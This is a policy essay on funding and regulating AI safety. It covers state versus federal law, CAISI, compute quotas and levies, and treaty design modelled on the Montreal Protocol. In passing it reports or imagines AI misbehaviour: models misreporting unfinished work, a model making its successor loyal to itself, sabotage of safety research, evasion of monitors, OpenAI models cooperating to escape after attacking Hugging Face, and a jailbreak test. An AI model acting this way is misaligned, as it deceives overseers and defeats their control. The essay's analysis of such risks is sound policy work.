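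Supporters of a single national rule worry about the cost of complying with many state laws. If each state's rules cost a developer an extra $2 million a year in legal and reporting work, fifty different laws would cost $100 million a year, a fifth of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual sales. The current cost is probably much lower, because the three existing laws resemble each other. For example, a company that reports every serious incident within 24 hours will meet both California's and New York's deadlines. The case for a national rule will become stronger if states start to set conflicting technical standards.

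States also face the free-rider problem, which is another argument for a national rule. California hosts many of the leading developers, so it could lose jobs and tax revenue by regulating them strictly, while most of the people its rules protect live elsewhere. People in Ohio can't vote out Californian legislators whose rules change the models they use. The federal government also has more classified information about weapons and cyberattacks than any state.

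These are good reasons for Congress to regulate, but not to stop states before it does. A July bill would have given the Commerce Secretary power to suspend dangerous models, but several analysts noticed that it would also have displaced state laws before the federal system was in place. A three-year ban on state laws is riskier still because companies release stronger models every few months.

State laws also allow experiments. Other states can copy Illinois's audits if they uncover serious faults, while audits that produce only paperwork would be a mistake in just one state's law. Comparisons between states will be imperfect because developers sell the same models everywhere and may adopt the strictest state's procedures nationwide, but Congress would still learn from even one state's experience with audits. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53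 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

The wording of a federal ban on state AI laws can leave years of uncertainty. The June draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A court would have to decide whether that wording covers a rule about selling a finished model. Some proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, but earlier court cases give little guidance on what the phrase would mean for AI, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains.

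The best compromise is probably to have minimum federal standards take effect before Congress restricts any state law. Companies would get common forms and deadlines, though not the complete uniformity that many of them want, and states could still require audits. Congress could later displace any state rules that turned out to duplicate or contradict federal ones.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

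Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered Congress a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

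The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI progresses. If a company produces a new generation every 180 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to 240 to 270 days, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. If AI has shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it to 90 to 120 days, slowing progress by two thirds to three quarters. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models. The rule would therefore have little effect while progress was slow, and the most effect during the rapid self-improvement it is meant to control.

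David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In this view, a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford to follow but its challengers can't. The MisAnthropic Statement, from critics who fear AI, similarly accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help to shape rules for its own products and has expertise that legislators lack. Compulsory tests also favour large companies, although a threshold like the $500 million in California's law would spare most start-ups. But the waiting period would mainly hurt whichever company is ahead, because its rivals could use those months to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it.

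Whether Anthropic gains from the plan is a separate question from whether the plan would make AI safer. Legislators can guard against regulatory capture, for instance by letting the regulator set the thresholds and by publishing the industry's advice. They also need a regulator with enough experts of its own to tell when that advice is wrong.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The closest thing to such a regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. CAISI tests models for capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. It also writes voluntary guidelines, studies foreign models and represents American interests in talks on international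 standards.

One early result shows why public testing is useful. In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Businesses choosing a model can use this finding for free, and neither DeepSeek nor its American rivals would have been a neutral source.

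CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, as Britain's institute does, and has no statutory power to demand access. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. The SAFE AI Act would turn CAISI into a much more powerful agency that could limit how fast companies advance.

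Its budget suits a much smaller job. Congress set aside about $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 financial year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, a guess that includes equipment and overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and $84 million for 280. Thirty-three people might be enough to test a few models a year, but they could not also work as testers inside half a dozen companies, set standards and check claims about compute.

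The case for $84 million doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the danger. By the valuation Shulman and Thornley use, the money would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 8 million. Nobody can show that CAISI would achieve even that, but better tests would also prevent ordinary fraud and cyberattacks. The amount is less than 0.1% of the $100 billion a year that Jones finds easy to justify.

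Even with more money, CAISI would struggle to hire experienced researchers, because AI companies pay them far more than the civil service does. It would need exemptions from normal pay scales or people on loan from universities. It would also need its own computers and secure access to unreleased models. If Congress gives the agency new duties before it has the staff to carry them out, the agency will have to rely on the companies' own tests, and the argument about regulatory capture will become much harder to answer.

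### Federal research grants

CAISI does its own testing, while other federal programmes pay outside researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST have made several grants for safety or closely related work:

| Grant | Amount ($ million) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first awards (2023) | 10.9 | Methods for making AI systems meet safety requirements |
| TRAILS, an institute led by the University of Maryland (five years from 2023) | 20 | Trustworthy AI and public participation in its design |
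| National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University (2024) | 9 | Tools for studying the inner workings of large models |
| AI measurement centre at Carnegie Mellon University (2024) | 6 | Better ways to test and evaluate AI |

These grants total about $46 million. Spread over four years, that is $11 million to $12 million a year, a little more than CAISI's budget. The list leaves out military research and smaller university grants, but much of the TRAILS money goes to fairness and public trust, which have little to do with catastrophic risks.

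Coefficient Giving provided part of the money for the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Joint funding lets a donor use the NSF's expert reviewers, much as companies use the British government's in the Alignment Project. It also makes a federal safety programme easier to start, though harder to sustain if the donor's priorities change.

The National Deep Inference Fabric comes closest to a public good. It lets researchers at many universities examine large open models on shared computers, so a small department can run experiments for which it would otherwise need its own laboratory. CalCompute could do something similar for California on a larger scale.

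The federal government spends much more on making AI useful than on AI safety research. In 2025 the NSF committed $75 million, more than all four grants in the table combined, to a project at the Allen Institute for AI that builds open models for scientists. Nvidia committed another $77 million. Safety researchers can benefit too, because they can inspect open models in ways that closed models don't allow.

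## Making developers pay: compute quotas and levies

The safety grants from the NSF and NIST come to about $12 million a year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $12 million about every two hours. Governments that can't or won't match such sums could make developers pay for safety research instead. A quota would require a company to use part of its own compute for safety research, while a levy would take money from the company and let someone else decide which research to fund.

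### An open letter and an older demand

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and their number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one immediately.

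The signatories wanted a way to slow everyone at once because every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, at about the same time.

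The letter didn't specify how much safety research anyone should do, but *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had already called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. At the time, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The paper's list of research subjects ranges from models that deceive their supervisors to the reduction of bias, so some of the money would do little to prevent catastrophes.

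Companies have made smaller voluntary pledges. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. It dissolved the team doing this research in May 2024. A company can drop such a pledge as soon as it finds a better use for the chips. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't reserve any compute for safety.

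### Seventy per cent for customers, a quarter for safety

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that American law require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group calls its proposals tentative and gives the percentages as examples.

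Take a company with $10 billion of compute a year. Gan's economic model of the same problem starts from a developer that gives 45% of its compute to customers, 5% to safety and 50% to capability research. The table compares that split with the third that Bengio and colleagues want (applied here only to compute) and with the quotas:

| Use of compute ($ billion) | Gan's starting split | One third of research for safety | AI Futures Project's quotas |
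|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Safety research | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Capability research | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

Under the quotas, safety research gets five times as much compute as before, and capability research gets a tenth as much. The company still spends $10 billion on compute, so the quotas hurt it mainly by slowing its progress.

Some companies would have to change even more. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so customers could probably use more, but perhaps not at today's prices. One study Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one. At an elasticity of one, a company that wants to sell 50% more has to cut its price by a third, which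 leaves its revenue unchanged.

The AI Futures Project put the quotas into its forecasting model. It assumed they would start when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. It counted the last 5% of compute as capability research and added the equivalent of another 5% for useful discoveries from the safety work. The group concludes that fixed shares gain most of their extra time early, while models are still relatively weak.

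Gan's equations give a rough estimate of the delay. They assume that a company that halves its capability compute still advances at 71% of its old pace, because extra chips have diminishing returns, and that its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, development takes 18 months from Automated Coder to systems that outdo the best human experts at almost everything. It would take about 28 months with the quotas and the same allowance for discoveries from safety work, or about 20 if a third of research compute went to safety. The quotas' deep cut adds only about ten months partly because a 5% share amounts to more computing every month as the company adds chips.

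Gan also asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers instead. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but delays no models. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. In Gan's main calculations, the compute should come from capability research if that research already uses more than about 64% of the compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. In early 2026, Anthropic used at least 73% of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so it is only suggestive, but it favours taking the compute from capability research, as the quotas do.

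### Telling safety work from capability work

A safety quota is hard to enforce because safety research can also make models more capable. Suppose a team trains a coding model to stop reporting unfinished work as complete. The model becomes safer because people can trust its reports. It may also become better at long tasks because it detects its own mistakes, and the company can then charge more for it. An inspector monitoring the chips couldn't tell which result the team wanted, because the training run would look the same either way.

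A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but not what the work is for. Even Anthropic's own estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels from a single week. Staff also know far more about their experiments than an inspector does, and they have a reason to label them as safety research. If the $10 billion company used a fifth of its reported safety compute for capability research, it would double its capability budget from $0.5 billion to $1 billion.

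Quotas would be hard to set even if companies labelled their research honestly. Gan tests a regulator who must fix the compute shares before knowing how safety research works, across 13 possible cases. Where safety research doesn't advance capabilities, the fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best comparable rule. Where it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even though the regulator knows exactly how the company uses its chips. Safety research that advances capabilities brings better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about this effect could have required more of it without leaving customers worse off.

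The AI Futures Project would make companies publish all results and code from their safety compute by default, so that nobody has to judge the purpose of each experiment. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay for the chips while its competitors got the results for free. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as code that reveals how a model is built, but they would see everything and make sure that the company published any capability gains. A company could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations.

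Publication weakens the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. Since a company has to spend the compute on something it will publish, it may as well choose work that improves its own products, even if rivals benefit too. It can also favor methods that suit its own models better than anyone else's. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a quota of about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies wasted all of it, and raise the quota once the rules worked. Gan's typical developer already spends 5%, so at first the main change would be the requirement to publish. That would still improve on the EU's AI Act, under which much of what companies learn stays private.

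The drawback is that some of the most relevant work can't safely be published. A company may refuse to use its newest code in a safety experiment if publication would reveal it to competitors, so researchers would work with older or simplified models. A monitoring method that works on those may fail on the model the company uses. A full account of how a model evades its monitors could also help attackers. More exceptions would solve this, but each one would require an auditor to make the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to avoid. As a compromise, companies could count a small amount of confidential work if they gave the results to a government institute such as CAISI.

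### Pauses, older models and risk limits

The AI Futures Project also describes three other ways to slow development:

- Pause: companies use all their compute for customers and stop improving their best models, while the government prepares a better system.
- Older models: companies may use AI in their AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Risk limit: outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must keep it below a limit such as 1% a month.

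The rule on older models, which would replace the quotas, resembles the waiting period in Amodei's plan but with a much longer wait. It would also have the most effect when progress was fastest, so even people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept it.

The paper favors the risk limit if the government can run it well. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The quotas would let the company keep using that model on 5% of its chips, while a risk limit would push it to withdraw the model until it had a remedy. A risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much compute, and let development speed up when there was good evidence of safety.

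Such a limit might still allow a high risk. They imagine a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed for 18 months, and about 40% under a risk limit that still keeps the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 42% in 18 months, or 60% if the limit stretched development to 30 months. A monthly limit therefore has to become stricter as development slows, or the extra time will increase the total risk.

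The risk estimates would also depend on assessors' opinions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, has published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports. But the AI Futures Project notes that one METR assessment of AI companies gave no numerical estimate of risk, which a legal limit would need. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A company that has to keep its risk low each month also has little reason to fund research that takes years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges these problems. Until assessors have a better record, quotas seem more practical, because an auditor can at least count compute.

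### Waiting for a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes redirecting companies' resources only after evidence of serious danger. The government would first decide which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into serving customers, building useful applications or making further automation safer. Making automation safer would include improving the models and protecting society against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

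This approach imposes little burden if the danger never appears. People who disagree about the future may also be able to agree on a threshold, because sceptics expect nobody to cross it.

It is hard to notice in time that a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has said that AI speeding up its own development may start to become a problem when the pace of progress doubles. In August 2026 it reported that this hadn't happened yet, but that it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE. IFP considers a scenario in which large jumps in capability come every week or even every day. If they came weekly, a regulator that took three months to confirm that a company had crossed a threshold could be a dozen jumps behind. Some of IFP's sample thresholds would also come too late, such as one that is crossed only when somebody has used an AI system to design and make an effective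 biological weapon.

The AI Futures Project would also wait for a milestone, roughly Automated Coder, before slowing development sharply. But it wants to try a safety quota of 5% to 20% now. Starting now seems wiser than waiting, since companies and auditors would have time to fix the publication rules before those rules mattered most.

IFP also leaves open how the government would encourage a company to move its resources. One of its suggestions is that CAISI sign contracts with developers and subsidise compute for their alignment teams, which would use taxpayers' money.

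### AI systems as safety researchers

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves, so the field could use $2.5 billion of compute a year even with relatively few human researchers. The same money would employ 5,000 people at $500,000 each, while the Alignment Project attracted only about 800 applications worldwide. IFP cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, between five and seven days.

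That result comes from one problem and two people, and the researchers could measure success with a score. Nobody has a similar score for whether a model secretly has aims of its own. Even so, the result changes what a safety budget can buy. A new researcher needs years of training, while a company with a capable model and enough chips can run a thousand copies of it tomorrow. As AI does more of the work, research depends more on compute and less on the supply of trained people, so a dollar of compute becomes more valuable relative to a dollar of salary. A grant that mainly pays salaries then buys less research than a compute quota of the same value.

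People still have to choose the research questions and check the answers. The AI Futures Project worries that a capable enough model could sabotage safety research, and such a model's checks of its own work would be unreliable. Publishing the research helps because outsiders can repeat the experiments.

AI researchers also affect when a company should spend its safety compute. In Gan's model, spending early is best because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. One developer in the model starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and reduces that to 5% halfway through development, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Another developer imposes the same total cost on customers but keeps its safety share constant, which cuts the probability only to 58%. The initial 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement.

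The AI Futures Project would do the opposite, starting at 5% and rising to 25%. It considers time late in development the most valuable, because more capable AI can then help with alignment. In Gan's model, later spending can be better only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. A gain that large is plausible if AI systems can replace large teams of researchers, but spending more early looks better if they can only solve problems whose solutions can be clearly scored.

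### Europe's fee on large platforms

Proposals for an AI safety levy are less detailed than those for quotas. Jones doesn't develop the idea of a tax on AI chips, and the AI Futures Project lists taxes as one possible tool without designing one. IFP proposes a fund that data-centre developers would pay into, which it estimates could raise $15 billion to $25 billion over five years, but the money would go to the electricity grid.

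The EU already makes one technology industry pay for its own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay an annual fee. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the bill among the companies. Each company's share depends on its number of users and whether it made a profit or loss the previous year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The law caps a company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, Brussels Signal (2025) reported.

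Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court, and the EU's General Court annulled them in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions, but the law required a separate act. The companies still had to pay because the court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, according to the legal journal eucrim, so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

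The companies also complained that profitable firms paid while loss-making rivals with many users paid nothing, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. That flaw would matter much more for AI. Epoch AI cites projections that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. A fee with the same cap would have raised nothing from one of the world's leading developers. Even a company with €10 billion of profit would pay at most €5 million, enough for about 33 AI Office staff at the €150,000 each assumed earlier.

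A levy on compute would apply to fast-growing companies even when they lose money. OpenAI's compute spending of $50 billion a year and Anthropic's of about $5.6 billion a quarter in mid-2026 total roughly $72 billion a year. A 1% levy on that would raise $720 million, several times what all governments spent on AI safety in 2025. A 25% quota would direct $18 billion of that compute to safety research, at least six times what the world now spends on it from all sources.

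### Quota or levy

A levy pays for research but hardly slows anyone down. The $10 billion company would pay $100 million at 1% and could use the rest as it liked. A compute quota of 25% for safety and 70% for customers would both support research and slow companies down. The slowdown is the weaker part, because it applies only to companies the government can regulate. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, so a ten-month delay could use up much of the American lead.

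Under a quota, the company also chooses what to study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted nine papers by AI companies on safety evaluations and none on multi-agent safety, which covers the dangers of interacting AI systems. According to IFP, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face two years later worked together to escape. The survey recommends that outside funders support subjects that companies neglect. A levy could pay for that work, and researchers would not depend on the goodwill of the companies they studied.

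Companies have the advantage in expertise because their staff know the newest models and can experiment on them before release. A public fund, like Britain's institute, would have that access only if companies agreed, so a law creating a levy should also give the researchers it funds secure access to unreleased models.

A quota could probably start sooner than a levy, since the companies already have the chips, the models and many of the researchers, though auditors and publication rules would take longer to arrange. A levy needs a tax law and a way to choose projects, and it may be challenged in court. The Alignment Project took seven months from opening to first grants. The Commission set its first platform fees in November 2023, and the General Court annulled Meta's and TikTok's almost two years later (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory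 fee*).

Companies would try to evade either a quota or a levy. A levy would be easier to audit, because checking payments and counting chips is easier than establishing the purpose of an experiment. But a company could move its computing abroad unless the levy covered every developer that sells in the country. Under the quotas, a company could have a friendly firm pose as a customer, use its models to produce training data, and sell the data back to it. If a tenth of the $7 billion for customers went on such arrangements, the company would gain $700 million of capability research, more than its whole legal allowance. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

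Both schemes grow with the industry, which is useful while the danger grows too. But an agency funded by a percentage of compute spending loses money when companies slow down, so it has a reason to oppose the restraint that safety may require. A levy on capability compute alone would be worse, because the AI Futures Project's quotas would cut the levy's revenue by nine tenths. The European platform fee avoids this problem because the Commission sets a budget first and then divides it among the platforms. A government could similarly fix a safety research budget for five years and charge each developer according to its share of the industry's compute, so that the fund would get the same amount whether AI development sped up or slowed down.

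## The ozone treaty: a rule and a fund in one agreement

A quota or levy binds only the developers that one government can reach. To bind companies everywhere, governments would need a treaty. The most successful treaty about a global public good is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Its members agreed to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. By November 2026 they had phased out 99.5% of those chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The treaty limits what countries may do, pays poorer ones to comply, and makes it expensive to stay outside.

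### What the treaty requires

The best known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of the damage grew, members turned the cut into a ban, and rich countries ended virtually all use by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 to do the same, with an 85% cut due by 2007, according to CSRwire.

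The treaty limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. If the treaty limited only production, a country could close its factories and buy the same chemicals abroad.

Members can bring forward the deadline for a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. Scott Barrett counts seven changes of these two kinds by 1998 in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't harm ozone, but they do warm the climate. World production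 and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That was seven years after the amendment was agreed, which is quick for a treaty, but AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

Members may not trade in the listed chemicals, or in products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stays out can't buy CFCs from members or sell them refrigerators filled with CFCs. The negotiators also planned to ban trade in goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts judged that ban unworkable, and members never adopted it.

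### The Multilateral Fund

In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create a fund that pays developing countries' costs of complying. Rich countries finance it according to the United Nations scale of assessments, the formula for dividing the UN's budget among its members, based mainly on national income. National income is harder for a country to understate than the benefit it expects from a public good.

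A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries runs the fund. Its decisions need two thirds of all votes and a majority within each group, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*. Any four members of either group can therefore block a project, so neither group can set terms or approve funding without support from the other.

The Multilateral Fund pays to close factories that make the chemicals, convert others to substitutes, set up national ozone offices, and train technicians and customs officers. In 2025 it approved $138 million for 286 projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. At roughly $150 million a year since then, the total would now be about $5 billion. Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending twenty times that on AI safety in a single year.

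Members set the fund's budget every three years:

| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, interest and other ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The latest budget is well below the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion that the treaty's expert panel said was needed for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Rich countries cut their new contributions by almost a third. They had some excuse, because the fund still held a lot of unspent money, and the Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate. But the treaty has no trade penalty for a rich country that argues for a smaller fund, and the result looks like ordinary free riding.

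### Why joining became better than staying out

Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, because no world government can compel countries. This means each country must be better off inside the treaty than outside it, given what the others do.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that gives up CFCs bears a cost of $3 billion, and its decision is worth $1 billion to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten give them up, each gains $7 billion. Now suppose that trade limits cost a country outside the treaty $0.5 billion for each member that it can no longer trade with. One country's gain or loss then depends on how many others have joined:

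| Other countries in the treaty | Joins ($ billion) | Stays out, no trade limits ($ billion) | Stays out, with trade limits ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

Without trade limits, each country is always $2 billion better off staying out, so nobody joins and everyone ends up with nothing. Trade limits make joining the better choice once more than four other countries have joined. Economists call this a coordination game, because each country wants to do what most of the others do. The trade limits don't help at the start, when there are few members to trade with. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

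The example leaves out what members lose when they stop trading with an outsider. A penalty that hurts those who impose it is a weak threat, but Barrett argues that leakage, the movement of CFC production to outsiders, made this one credible. If production had moved, the members' own cuts would have done little to protect the ozone layer. Cutting off trade prevents that, so members had a reason to carry out the threat, though by 2008 they had never needed to.

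The payments compensate countries that would otherwise lose from the treaty. Suppose that one of the ten countries is poor and places no value on the ozone layer. If the other nine join, it loses $3 billion by joining and $4.5 billion by staying out. It will join, but only because the others have made staying out worse, and it will be worse off than if there were no treaty. If the nine cover its $3 billion cost, it loses nothing, and each of them pays $0.33 billion and gains $1 billion from the extra protection. Barrett thinks this compensation makes the threat of trade limits fair. He also warns that it moves the free-rider problem to the donors, each of whom would rather let the other eight pay.

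A penalty large enough to stop countries from leaving a treaty should also stop them from cheating, because the most a member can gain by cheating is roughly what it would gain by leaving. When Russia said in the 1990s that it would miss its deadlines, the other members implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the threat worked.

Members never imposed the trade limits on an outsider, so it is hard to tell how much the limits mattered. Ozone loss was also an unusually easy problem to solve. According to Barrett, it harmed every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals cost little by comparison. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the old one. Some countries would have given up CFCs without the threat of a penalty, but it seems unlikely that nearly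 all would have.

### Kyoto, a treaty without a penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no limits, and a country that stayed out faced no comparable trade penalty. The United States never ratified it.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to emit 6% less than in 1990. By 2005 its emissions were about 30% above that target. Under the treaty's compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could ask for a generous one and cancel the penalty. The rules also weren't legally binding. Canada announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing.

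CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so the Montreal Protocol slowed climate change almost by accident. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 it had reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

Adding trade limits to Kyoto would have been difficult. Almost every product causes some emissions, and customs officers can't see how much coal went into a steel beam. Broad penalties might also start a trade war, especially if the penalised countries thought the treaty unfair. Barrett recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with a penalty that suits it. This is a reason for an AI treaty to cover something specific that inspectors can find, such as the largest computing clusters, rather than AI in general.

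### Can fear of a disaster replace a penalty?

Countries might not need a penalty if they all believed that free riding would lead to catastrophe. Economists and biologists have tested this idea in lab experiments where groups lose money if they miss a joint target.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put German students into 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to the others. If a group's account reached €120, or €20 a person, its members kept whatever money they had left. If the account fell short, the chance that they would lose all of that money was 90% in ten groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the rest.

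A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 when the chance of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Paying was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%, and even then half the groups failed, some of them narrowly.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how groups behave when nobody knows the threshold for danger. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

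Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the spin of a wheel would later set the number between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether students knew the size of the loss, which could range from €10 to €20.

| Experiment | Condition | Groups that avoided the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 90% chance of loss | 5 of 10 |
| | 50% chance of loss | 1 of 10 |
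| | 10% chance of loss | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Target and loss known | 8 of 10 |
| | Only the loss unknown | 10 of 10 |
| | Only the target unknown | 0 of 10 |
| | Both unknown | 0 of 10 |

When the target was known, a student who held back the last few chips would cost everyone €15, including himself. When it was unknown, one more €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. The chip was worth less to its buyer than its price, at most €0.20 (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05), although it was worth up to €2 to the group. The students understood the danger, but groups that didn't know the target contributed 77 chips on average after proposing 166.

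An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

We can't infer from these results how often governments would fail. The students were equally rich, stood to lose a few euros and made their decisions in a single session. Governments differ in wealth and power, answer to voters, negotiate for years and can punish each other. With only ten groups in each condition, the exact success rates are also uncertain. The Magdeburg experiment does show the effect of knowing the threshold, because similar students faced the same costs and only their information differed. The gap between 18 successes in 20 and none in 20 is too large to be due to chance.

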